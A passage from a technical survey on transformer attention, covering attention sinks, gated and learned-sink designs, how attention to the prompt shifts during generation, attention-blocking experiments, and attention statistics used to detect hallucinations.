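The most common explanation starts from the softmax. A head's weights must sum to 1 even if no token is relevant to the current query. A token whose value vector is close to zero offers a way out, because attention spent on it adds almost nothing to the output. If $s$ is the sink's weight and $p_j$ are the other weights rescaled to sum to 1, the head's output is approximately

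$$y \approx (1 - s) \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} p_j v_j .$$

The factor $1-s$ scales each head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes it as an implicit gate that each head sets separately.

Measurements in Llama 3 8B fit this account. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state is unusually large, but its keys and values are much smaller than those of other tokens. The first token still gets high attention scores because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. The researchers also trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a sigmoid in place of the softmax, so the attention weights no longer had to sum to 1, and no sinks appeared.

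Rizwan and colleagues changed the training task instead. When their small model had to predict a token at every position, the first token received an average of 31.6% of attention. When the model had to predict only the final answer, with the same architecture and data, the first token received 4.9%. This is consistent with the idea that sinks form when a head must produce an output but has nothing useful to attend to. However, the 31.6% average comes from three training runs that varied widely, with shares of 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%.

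*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tests the gate account by giving models an explicit gate. Gates that respond to the current hidden state eliminated sinks entirely, but gates that depend only on a token's position or identity did not. Sinks therefore seem to serve a function that must adapt to the text, which a fixed gate can't do.

This explains why a sink is useful but not why the first token becomes one. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* traces the first token's role to the averaging inside attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector is never averaged with others and varies more than the averaged vectors at later positions. A few neurons in the feed-forward layers then greatly amplify the difference. Other researchers, cited by Cunningham and Muça Cirone, propose that sinks slow down the mixing of information between tokens. That is compatible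 with the gate account, since a head that attends mostly to a sink mixes in little information from other tokens.

### The statistics without the first token

In the ten-token example from the previous section, one prompt token had a weight of 0.50. Suppose this token is the first in the text and is a sink. The second column of figures leaves it out and rescales the other weights to sum to 1.

| Measure | All ten tokens | Without the first token |
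|---|---|---|
| Prompt's attention share | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| $R$ | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Gini coefficient within the prompt | 0.659 | 0.293 |
| Gini coefficient within the generated text | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Gini coefficient of all tokens | 0.572 | 0.382 |
| Entropy of all tokens (nats) | 1.66 | 1.94 |

With the first token included, which may carry no content, the head seems to attend slightly more to the prompt than to the generated text, and to concentrate on a small part of the prompt. Without that token, the head attends more to the generated text, and its attention within the prompt is fairly even.

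The effect is just as large in real models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's ICML 2026 paper has figures for two smaller models as well as the Llama 8B entropy figures given earlier.

| Model | Entropy with the first token (nats) | Entropy without it | Effective tokens with it | Effective tokens without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.40 | 2.42 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3B | 1.21 | 2.54 | 3.4 | 12.7 |
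| Llama 8B | 1.21 | 2.61 | 3.4 | 13.6 |

The 8B model's attention is more concentrated than the 1B model's when the first token is included, but more spread out when it is left out. A study that compared model sizes by ordinary attention entropy, which includes the first token, would therefore mostly be comparing the sizes of the models' attention sinks.

If all heads were alike, a first-token share of about 75% would account for the whole 1.40-nat gap for the 8B model. The measured share of 70.8% accounts for 1.24 nats. The remaining 0.16 nats probably come from differences between heads, which the average share does not show.

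### Whether to leave sinks out

The argument for excluding attention sinks is that most questions about attention concern content. For example, if a marker at the start of the text holds 70% of the weight, it is harder to tell whether the model is attending to an instruction.

But attention sinks do affect the model's predictions. Rizwan and colleagues recount a well-known result on models that process endless text with a limited cache. Prediction error rises by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out of the cache, and keeping just four of them brings it back down. Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 8B without changing its attention weight. Predictions got steadily worse, which suggests that the sink does more than absorb attention. The researchers found that the sink's value vector points slightly away from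 those of other tokens, and argue that it cancels the small contributions that add up when a head gives a little weight to many irrelevant tokens.

Some sinks may also pass a substantial vector to other tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), which studies image models, distinguishes sinks whose value vectors are at most a fifth of the usual length from "broadcast" sinks, whose value vectors are at least half the usual length. In one model with added register tokens, which take over the role of sinks, most sinks had short value vectors, but some were broadcast sinks. Excluding a broadcast sink from the statistics leaves out information that many tokens receive.

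These experiments are good reasons not to remove sinks from a running model, but weaker reasons to count a sink as attention to the prompt. Whether a sink acts as a volume control or cancels noise, it does not retrieve what the user wrote. The best solution is to treat sinks as a third group. In the ten-token example, the shares are then 0.50 for the sink, 0.15 for the rest of the prompt and 0.35 for the generated text. Deleting the sink token and rescaling would hide the fact that half of the head's attention went to it.

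Rescaling has another drawback when a head gives nearly all its attention to the sink. Suppose the head gives 0.990 to the sink, 0.009 to one word of the prompt and 0.001 to the generated text. After the sink is removed and the rest rescaled, the head appears to give 90% of its attention to the prompt, although it is nearly inactive. In a plain average over heads, it would count as much as a head that gives all its attention to content. Weighting each head by $1-s$ prevents this.

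The numbers also depend on which tokens count as sinks. Su and colleagues list initial tokens, strong delimiters and words with little meaning, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone report several sinks in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, so dropping only the first token would leave the others in. Cunningham and Muça Cirone flag a token as a sink if its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 to that of the marker that begins the text. This avoids discarding a token just because it gets a lot of attention. Line breaks in code, for example, draw heavy attention but may hold a summary of the line.

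### Gates, learned sinks and hybrid models

Newer designs change how much attention goes to sinks, and some remove the need for them. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's hidden state. They compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters.

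| Gate | Average gate value | First token's attention share |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.467 |
| On the head's output, one value per dimension | 0.116 | 0.048 |
| On the head's output, one value per head | 0.172 | 0.073 |
| On the head's output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 0.301 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 0.297 |
| On the head's output, same for every input | 0.335 | 0.364 |
| On the head's output, limited to values above 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.451 |

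The sink nearly disappears only if each head has its own gate on its output, the gate depends on the current token, and the gate can close almost completely. In one layer, the first token's share of attention fell from 83% to 4%. Qiu and colleagues report that the Qwen3-Next models use the most effective version of the gate.

Suppressing sinks did not hurt the gated models. On RULER, a test of long-text skills, the gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and the ungated one 79.5. After an adjustment that extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Sinks therefore serve a function in ordinary models, but a model with another way to reduce a head's output doesn't need them. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), exactly how the gates suppress sinks remains unclear.

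Two models can therefore divide their attention to content in the same way and still get very different attention statistics. Suppose that in both models, 30% of the attention that doesn't go to the first token goes to the rest of the prompt and 70% to the generated text. In the ungated model, the first token receives 46.7% of all attention, so the prompt's total share, including that token, is 63%. In the gated model, the first token receives 4.8%, and the total is 33%. The ungated model seems to rely on the prompt about twice as much, but the whole difference comes from the sink.

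Leaving out the sink lets us compare attention shares between ordinary and gated models, but not how strongly their heads contribute. In an ordinary model, the weight outside the sink, $1-s$, roughly indicates the strength of a head's contribution. In a gated model, the gate controls this strength, and its values don't appear in the attention matrix. A token with an attention weight of 0.5 may contribute almost nothing if the gate is nearly closed.

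A gate doesn't always work this way. In Rizwan and colleagues' small models, a gate reduced the first token's share only from 0.316 to 0.261, well within the variation between training runs. The average gate value was 0.686, so the gates had stayed mostly open after brief training. Researchers therefore have to measure the sink in each model rather than infer it from the architecture.

Other models have a learned sink term. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the formula and notes that recent open models use it:

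$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{n=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d_k})} .$$

Each head learns its own number $b$, which acts as an extra token that takes attention but has no value vector, so the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1. In the "Cats chase mice" example, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. With $b = 3$, the denominator rises from 11.11 to 31.19 and the weights fall from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

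The new weights are the old ones multiplied by 0.356. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a learned sink term always multiplies all of a head's ordinary weights by the same gate value, so the ranking of tokens doesn't change. The Gini coefficient also stays the same because it satisfies the Scaling criterion. Attention shares and entropy change unless the researcher first rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the example, the prompt's share is 0.32 before rescaling and 0.91 after.

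A learned sink also makes the numbers depend on text length, because the term $\exp(b)$ is fixed while the sum over real tokens grows with the text. If $\exp(b)$ is 100 and the real tokens' exponentials average 1, the real tokens together get 0.50 of the attention at 100 tokens and 0.91 at 1,000. Unscaled attention to the generated text would then rise partly because the sink's share fell.

In sparse attention, the baseline for dilution should count only the tokens a head selects. If a head selects 2,000 tokens out of 100,000, an even share for the prompt is the fraction of those 2,000 that are prompt tokens. Su and colleagues note that many of these methods deliberately keep the sink tokens, so the first token can remain available after most of the prompt has dropped out. In that case, the prompt's share of attention consists largely of attention to the sink.

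Hybrid models combine several of these changes. According to Rizwan and colleagues, only 24 of the 93 layers in the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 have softmax attention, and those layers have gates designed to make sinks unnecessary. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also found that sinks in hybrid models fall less consistently on the tokens with the largest hidden-state values. A method that finds sinks by looking for such values may work on an ordinary transformer but miss sinks in a hybrid.

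| Design | Where surplus attention goes | Sum of weights on real tokens | Adjustment before comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | The first token and other sinks | 1 | Report sinks as a separate group |
| Gated attention | Largely unnecessary, since the gate can shrink the output | 1 | Measure any remaining sink and report gate values |
| Learned sink term | The extra term in the denominator | Less than 1 | Rescale, and report the sum before rescaling |
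| Sigmoid without normalisation | Nowhere, since weights can all be small | Not fixed | Rescale, and report the sum before rescaling |
| Hybrid | Depends on the softmax layers that remain | 1 in ordinary softmax layers | Report which layers the figures cover |

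## The shift of attention from the prompt to the generated text

As a model writes, the prompt's share of its attention usually falls. Some of this fall is dilution, because attention is spread over more tokens as the text grows, so the fall is informative only if it differs from what dilution alone would produce. Studies that average over many texts mostly report a smooth decline, but those that match attention to what the model is writing at each moment find that attention keeps returning to particular parts of the prompt.

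### Plateaus and drops in a conversation

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues investigated why chatbots gradually stop following their system prompt, the text at the start of a conversation that sets a chatbot's behaviour (for example, "Always reply in French"). They had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. At every round they asked one of them a test question to check whether it still followed its prompt. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less, and even began to follow the other chatbot's.

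To look for a cause, they tracked the system prompt's share of attention in one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote an answer and dropped sharply between answers.

Dilution alone would give a different pattern. Suppose the system prompt has 50 tokens, each speaker's turn has 150, and the head spreads its attention evenly.

| Chatbot's answer | System prompt's share at the start | Share at the end |
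|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Third | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Here the share falls by 0.11 during the first answer and by only 0.04 during the other speaker's reply. Li and colleagues observed the reverse in this head. The system prompt lost almost no attention while the chatbot was writing, but it did lose attention during the other speaker's text. So dilution alone doesn't explain the shift, but attention isn't mainly moving to the model's current answer either.

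This is one of 1,024 heads in an old model. The formula for the share also sums from the first token of the text, so the share may include an attention sink.

Li and colleagues explain the plateaus with a theorem about a simplified transformer. It shows that the hidden states of generated tokens stay within a narrow cone of directions around those of the system prompt, whereas user text can widen the cone. But the theorem doesn't determine attention shares. A new token inside the cone still adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, which could lower the prompt's share.

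They report only that falling attention and drifting answers occur together. Their remedy, split-softmax, increases the system prompt's share of attention from $S$ to $S^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to match. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.20. In LLaMA2-chat-70B, this kept the chatbot to its system prompt at least as well as two other methods that reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test by the same amount. More attention to the system prompt therefore makes this model follow it more closely, but the drift could still have another cause, such as the chatbot imitating its partner.

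### A falling share in code models

Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, measured the prompt's share of attention in the last layer of five code models as they generated solutions to HumanEval's 164 Python problems. In all five, the share fell over the first 400 generated tokens. Tian and Zhang conclude that the models attend less and less to the user's request, and suggest that this is an important cause of wrong programs.

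The curves are not compared with the decline expected from dilution, which lowers the prompt's share of attention as the text grows. If a head attended evenly to all tokens, the share of a 150-token prompt would drop to 0.27 after 400 generated tokens, so even a head with no preference would show a steep decline. The later part of each curve is also based on fewer problems, because many programs end before 400 tokens.

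As a check, they repeated the measurement with gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if an input token changed slightly. The prompt's share fell again. But they calculated this share the same way, dividing the prompt's total by the total for all tokens. Generating more tokens also increases this denominator, so the same objection applies.

The evidence on errors comes from the length of programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems.

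| Average length | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed | 294 | 475 | 400 | 390 |
| Programs that failed | 418 | 664 | 784 | 622 |

The paper's table gives no unit for length, but an appendix measures length in characters, words and lines. Failed programs were longer than those that passed at every level of difficulty. This is consistent with the idea that writing more code weakens the prompt's influence, but equally consistent with a model writing long, roundabout code because it hasn't understood the problem. Difficulty also varies a lot within each of the three levels. The programs that passed were shorter on hard problems than on medium ones, probably because the hard problems that models can solve tend to have short solutions.

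Tian and Zhang then built a remedy, which raised the share of problems solved by up to 12.9 percentage points. It runs the model twice at each step, once normally and once with the important part of the prompt masked, and combines the two sets of output scores:

$$\text{new score} = \omega \cdot \text{score with prompt} + (1-\omega) \cdot \text{score with prompt masked} .$$

Suppose token A scores 2.0 with the prompt and 1.0 without it, while token B scores 2.2 either way. Normally the model would pick B. With $\omega = 1.25$, A scores 2.25 and B still scores 2.2, so the model picks A, the token whose score the prompt raises.

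The method amplifies the prompt's effect on the output, by whichever route it occurs, without changing any attention weights. Its success therefore doesn't show that lost attention caused the errors. The main reported gains also come from using the method only when the model's first program fails a test, so it can repair programs but not spoil good ones. Across the six models tested, the average gain on HumanEval was 7.4 points with this safeguard and 4.7 without it.

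The method helped most on problems with long prompts, by 11.7 points on average, against 1.1 for short ones. This would support the attention account if attention dilution were worse with long prompts, as Tian and Zhang argue, but by the share they measured, it is worse with short ones. If attention were spread evenly, then after 200 generated tokens a 100-token prompt would have a share of 0.33 and a 300-token prompt 0.60. A simpler explanation is that the models had more room to improve on problems with long prompts, since they solved only 30.8% of them, compared with 74.3% of those with short prompts.

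### What a fitted curve can show

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, come closest to a direct comparison with dilution. They study control prefixes, short pieces of text such as "Very positive:" that steer the tone or topic of what a model writes. They measured the attention share of the prefix at each generation step $t$ and fitted the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{C}{t + D} ,$$

where $C$ and $D$ are constants. They report a close fit for three methods of control in GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters.

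Pure dilution gives this form. If attention is spread evenly over $P$ prefix tokens, $Q$ other prompt tokens and $t$ generated tokens, the prefix's share is $P/(t + P + Q)$, so $C = P$ and $D = P + Q$. But a head with a constant preference for the prefix gives the same form. If each prefix token gets $r$ times the weight of each token outside the prefix, the prefix's share is $rP/(t + rP + Q)$. The table uses a prefix of 4 tokens and 6 other prompt tokens.

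| Preference for prefix tokens | Fitted curve | Share at $t = 0$ | $t = 64$ | $t = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($r = 1$) | $4/(t+10)$ | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Tenfold ($r = 10$) | $40/(t+46)$ | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

A good fit therefore suggests that the model's preference for the prefix, whatever its size, stays about the same as the text grows. The constants could be more informative than the quality of the fit. For a single head, $C/P$ is the strength of the preference, and $D - C$ should equal $Q$, which is known in advance. A clear mismatch would show that something other than dilution was affecting attention.

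Control weakened as the texts got longer. With the strongest of the three methods, a classifier judged 96.1% of 64-token texts to have the right sentiment, but only 89.1% of 512-token texts. Within the 512-token texts, the figure was 92.5% for the first half and 74.9% for the second. For the simplest method, which puts the prefix in front of the text, accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 64.6%, although the share of a short prefix falls several-fold between 64 and 512 tokens.

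Yang and colleagues' remedy adds $\alpha \ln(l/P)$ to the attention score of each prefix token before the softmax, where $l$ is the total length of the text and $P$ is the length of the prefix. With $\alpha = 1$, a prefix that would otherwise get an even share keeps about half of the attention however long the text becomes. The GPT-2 experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$, which raised the simplest method's accuracy at 512 tokens from 64.6% to 73.3%. The texts became less fluent, as measured by perplexity, which rose from 23.7 to 35.7.

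This is better evidence than a change to the output scores, because it shows that attention to the prefix affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that dilution was the problem, because extra attention to the prefix could improve control even if dilution hadn't weakened it. The gain for the simplest method also didn't grow steadily with length. It was 5.0 points at 64 tokens, 8.7 at 256, 4.2 at 384 and 8.7 at 512. At 256 tokens, a fixed boost did slightly better than one that grew with the text for the simplest method (79.1% against 76.9%), but worse for the strongest method. None of the tests went beyond 512 tokens.

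### Attention that returns to the image and the instructions

Averaging attention over many texts at the same generation step hides each token's role. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) groups generated tokens by their role in the answer to avoid this. It covers four open models that process images and text: LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion.

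The main task pairs a photograph of a fruit with an unrelated maths puzzle. The model must name the fruit in one sentence and answer the puzzle in the next, using fixed wording. Only one of the two inputs is useful for each sentence, so it is clear which part of the prompt the model needs at each point.

At each step, Gupta and colleagues computed the shares of attention that went to the image, the puzzle, the instructions and the text generated so far, averaged over all layers and heads. They then subtracted from each share its average over all steps and examples. This removes the constant part of a share, such as the roughly 0.3 that went to the first token in one example. It doesn't remove dilution, because a share that falls steadily as the text gets longer will still be above its average early on and below it later.

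The share of attention that each part of the prompt received changed with the task. The table shows how many percentage points higher each share was when the model gave the relevant answer than when it wrote the words leading up to it.

| Part of the prompt | LLaVA 0.5B | LLaVA 7B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, at the fruit's name | +6.3 | +6.1 | +4.8 | +3.0 |
| Puzzle, at the numerical answer | +0.9 | +13.0 | +9.5 | +7.5 |

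Attention to the instructions peaked at the start of the answer and again when the model moved from the fruit to the puzzle. In the two 7-billion-parameter models, the instructions' share of attention was 4.4 and 1.2 points higher at this transition than at the fruit's name.

Dilution can't cause these peaks, because it can only reduce the share of attention that a fixed part of the prompt receives. The clearest case is the reversed order, where the model solves the puzzle first and attention to the image peaks near the end of the answer, when the text is longest. Similarly, on a task with two questions about one chart, attention to the image rose once for each answer. In Qwen2-7B, a language model without vision, attention moved in the same way between a maths puzzle and a paragraph about a sport.

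A peak in attention to the image may reflect the token the model has just written as well as the one it is about to write. Attention to the image was high when the model chose the word "strawberry", and still high one step later, when "strawberry" was the newest token and supplied the query.

Attention to the generated text rose throughout the answer in all four models. Gupta and colleagues don't compare this rise with dilution, but the effect of dilution would be tiny here. An image can take up several thousand tokens, and 20 generated tokens next to 3,000 others would get 0.7% of the attention if it were spread evenly. A rise of even a few percentage points would therefore mean that the models give their own recent words more than an even share. The answers were at most 25 tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about what happens over hundreds of tokens.

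### Two forms of attention blocking

A peak in attention shows which tokens a head weights most, but the model might have generated the same word without attending to them. Researchers test this with attention blocking: they set the attention to chosen tokens to zero and compare the output with the normal one.

The effect of blocking a token depends on whether it is blocked before or after the softmax. In the "Cats chase mice" example, the attention weights from "mice" to the three tokens are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a researcher blocks "Cats" by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, the other two weights grow to 0.73 and 0.27. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other two at 0.24 and 0.09 and shrinks the head's output.

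Gupta and colleagues distinguish two forms of blocking by which tokens it applies to:

- Lazy blocking stops only the current token from attending to the chosen part of the prompt. In the example, "mice" can't attend to "Cats", but "chase" still can. From the second layer upward, "mice" can pick up information about "Cats" from the hidden state of "chase".
- Total blocking stops every token after the chosen part from attending to it. "Chase" loses access to "Cats" too, so no information about "Cats" can reach "mice" by either route.

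They blocked the image at the single step where the model names the fruit, and separately during the words before that step. The figures are the percentages of fruits the models named correctly.

| Blocking of the image | LLaVA 0.5B | LLaVA 7B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
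| Total, during the words before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

The models depended on the image when their attention to it peaked, but not immediately before. In both 7-billion-parameter models, total blocking reduced performance by about 18 points more than lazy blocking. This difference measures the image information already stored in other tokens. In the Qwen models, the image comes after the puzzle and the instructions, so the only tokens after it are a few formatting markers and the model's own output.

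Accuracy under total blocking isn't zero, and the reasons differ between models. LLaVA 7B guessed common fruits, mostly bananas and apples. Qwen 7B often denied that there was an image. Because the blocking lasted only one step, the Qwen models could also recover, as in "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges", which counted as correct. The smallest model used nouns from the puzzle, answering that the fruit in the image was "cats" or "cookies". It did this more often under lazy blocking, and also denied the fruit more often, so its accuracy was lower there than under total blocking.

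When Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the instructions at the transition between tasks, the share of cases in which LLaVA 7B answered the puzzle fell from 83.9% to 0.2%, and Qwen 3B's fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Both models usually named the fruit and stopped. When attention to the generated text was blocked throughout, LLaVA 7B named a fruit in only 25.9% of cases and often got stuck repeating "the fruit in the fruit in the". A model evidently needs its own text to track its position in a sentence, so attention to that text doesn't necessarily mean the model is using the prompt less.

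Small improvements in these experiments are less trustworthy than the large losses. Blocking the instructions at the transition appeared to raise LLaVA 7B's accuracy on the fruit from 64.9% to 70.7%. But the model had already written the fruit's name by then, so the gain must come from another difference between the runs or from the automatic grading. The gains of 4 to 6 points in the last row of the table, and a similar one from blocking the first token, may have the same cause.

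The effect of the opposite intervention, boosting attention, depends heavily on timing. In another task, a caption misstates how two objects in a photograph are arranged, and the model has to describe both the photograph and the caption. LLaVA 7B attended mainly to the caption even when describing the photograph, and got both parts right in 21.3% of cases. Gupta and colleagues multiplied its attention to the relevant source by 50 at the first token of each phrase that states the arrangement, such as "to the left of", then rescaled the weights, which raises a share of 0.076 to 0.80. The success rate rose to 49.8%. Boosting attention to the image throughout the answer instead lowered the rate to 8.6%, so a high average share for the image does not guarantee a good answer. For Qwen 7B, whose attention already peaked in the right places, the well-timed boost added only 2.7 points.

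### How answers follow a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before their answer, so they have generated most of the text by the time the answer begins. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the trace the answer's tokens attend. It studies the middle and later layers of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on school maths problems.

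For each answer token, they rescaled its attention weights on the trace to sum to 1 and computed the weighted average position, which they call the centroid. In a trace of four tokens at positions 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a centroid of 0.50, and the same weights in reverse order give 0.75.

In correct solutions, the centroid moved forward through the trace as the answer progressed. The first words of the answer attended mostly to the start of the trace and the last words to its end, with repeated returns to key points such as the plan and the conclusion. The most likely explanation is that the model restates its reasoning in order and attends to the passage it is restating. Dilution can't move the centroid, because the trace is complete before the answer starts and the weights on it always sum to 1. A simple preference for nearby text doesn't explain the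 movement either. If a head's weights fall by a fixed percentage for each token of distance, each new answer token reduces all the weights on the trace by the same factor, which leaves the centroid in place.

Three annotators judged whether each of 200 randomly chosen solutions showed this pattern, and they agreed on 197. Of the 162 solutions with the pattern, 159 were correct, compared with 12 of the 35 without it. In a second sample with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, 48 of the 50 correct ones had the pattern and 4 of the 50 incorrect ones did. The association is strong, but a clear and orderly trace could produce both a correct answer and orderly attention.

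Chen and colleagues also used the pattern to choose examples for steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states as it generates text. The largest gain in accuracy on the three main maths tests was 2.6 points, from 85.8% to 88.4%. In the same case, steering with examples chosen in the ordinary way reached 87.5%. Since steering alters the hidden states and not the attention weights, the gain doesn't show that orderly attention itself improves answers.

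The rescaling does not establish how much the model attends to the user's question while answering, but it shows that the model can attend selectively to particular steps in the text it has generated.

### How generated tokens carry the prompt

The model may still use information from the prompt even as a growing share of its attention goes to the generated text, because the generated tokens can carry that information in two ways.

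The first is through the words themselves. Once a model has written "The fruit in the image is strawberry", it can get the fruit's name from that sentence when generating later tokens, without attending to the image. Reasoning models often restate the question and its conditions at the start of their trace, and can then use the restatement when generating the answer.

The second is through hidden states, which can hold details of the prompt that never appeared in words. Suppose that in the second layer, the current token gives 0.3 of its attention to the prompt and 0.7 to generated tokens. If those generated tokens gave 0.6 of their own attention to the prompt in the first layer, then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 of the current token's attention leads back to the prompt, directly or through one intermediate token. This calculation leaves out the value vectors and the part of each hidden state that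 doesn't come from attention, but it shows how a direct share of 0.3 can understate the connection to the prompt. The gap between lazy and total blocking in the 7-billion-parameter models is experimental evidence for such indirect routes.

If the model misinterprets the prompt and restates it wrongly, later tokens that rely on the restatement will repeat the mistake. A falling prompt share could therefore matter even when information about the prompt still reaches the current token. Attention shares can't distinguish an accurate restatement from a wrong one, since both may draw the same amount of attention.

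Direct attention can also matter when it is a very small share of the total. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how the first word of a reasoning trace affects the trace's length. Traces that begin with "Okay" tend to be much longer than those that begin with "To" or "First". In one experiment, they changed only the first word of existing traces and kept the next 199 tokens. When they replaced "Okay" or "Alright" with "To", the average remaining length in a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 1,461 tokens to 419.

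The first word's influence was concentrated at a few later positions. The 10% of positions where the next-word probabilities depended most on the first word accounted for 69–82% of the total difference, and the model tended to attend more to the first word there. Liu and colleagues applied lazy blocking to the first word at only the most sensitive positions, which made up between 0.6% and 23.2% of the trace, depending on the model, the test and the threshold. This shrank the difference in length between traces starting with "Okay" and "First" by 51–96%. Blocking every third position had less effect, although it affects more of the trace.

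That word is a generated token, but a word in the prompt could work the same way. If a model gives an instruction 0.10 of its attention at one step in twenty and none at the others, the instruction's average share is 0.005, and on a plot of the average the model would seem to have stopped using it. The part of the length difference that remained after blocking may have come from information that passed through the hidden states of the tokens in between, which lazy blocking doesn't change.

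## Attention statistics as predictors of wrong answers

Attention statistics can predict whether a model's answer is wrong, often well above chance. It is harder to show that faulty attention causes the errors. Wrong answers tend to be longer, as with the failed programs that Tian and Zhang examined, and to come from harder questions. Length and difficulty both change attention statistics, so the statistics can predict errors even if nothing went wrong in the model's attention.

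### Training and scoring a detector

Researchers first collect a model's answers and label each one right or wrong. For every answer, they compute a statistic such as the Gini coefficient for each head, which turns the answer into a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_m$. They then usually fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of an error as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b - \sum_k \beta_k x_k\right)} .$$

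Training chooses the constant $b$ and one coefficient $\beta_k$ for each head.

The usual measure of how well a detector works on new answers is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random right one. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

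### Lookback Lens

Chuang and colleagues built their detector, Lookback Lens, on the lookback ratios of all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions using documents in the prompt. GPT-4o then marked as hallucinations any statements that the source text didn't support.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, marked passages | AUROC, 8-token windows |
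|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 0.912 | 0.871 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.660 |

The last column is closer to real use, where nobody knows in advance where a hallucination begins and ends. In that setting, a detector trained on one task was only moderately useful on the other. A detector trained on hidden states from layer 28 did better on its own task (0.973 and 0.952) but worse on the other (0.577 and 0.588).

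The classifier linked a higher lookback ratio, which means relatively more attention to the document, to accurate text for some heads and to hallucination for others. Both kinds of head helped when the detector moved from questions to summaries. The 100 heads with the most positive coefficients gave an AUROC of 0.754, the 100 with the most negative gave 0.744, and the 100 with the largest coefficients of either sign gave 0.828. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the heads whose higher ratios were linked to hallucination keep the text consistent with itself.

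The coefficients are weak evidence for that, because a coefficient's sign depends on the other heads in the classifier. If two heads have nearly the same ratios, the classifier can use the small difference between them by giving one a positive coefficient and the other a negative one.

### Gini coefficients in medical image models

*MAGIC* applies the same design to two models that answer questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med-7B and MedGemma-4B. The questions come from datasets on radiology (VQA-RAD), pathology (PathVQA) and endoscopy (Kvasir-VQA-x1). The classifier uses one Gini coefficient for each head's attention to the question and another for its attention to the image. *MAGIC* grades the answers with an automatic score called GREEN and counts anything below a perfect 1 as a hallucination. This label is rough because GREEN was designed for radiology reports and the threshold treats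 small and large mistakes alike.

The table gives the AUROC on each dataset's test questions.

| Attention used | LLaVA-Med: VQA-RAD | PathVQA | Kvasir | MedGemma: VQA-RAD | PathVQA | Kvasir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix, undivided | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| To the question | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| To the image | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
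| Both | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

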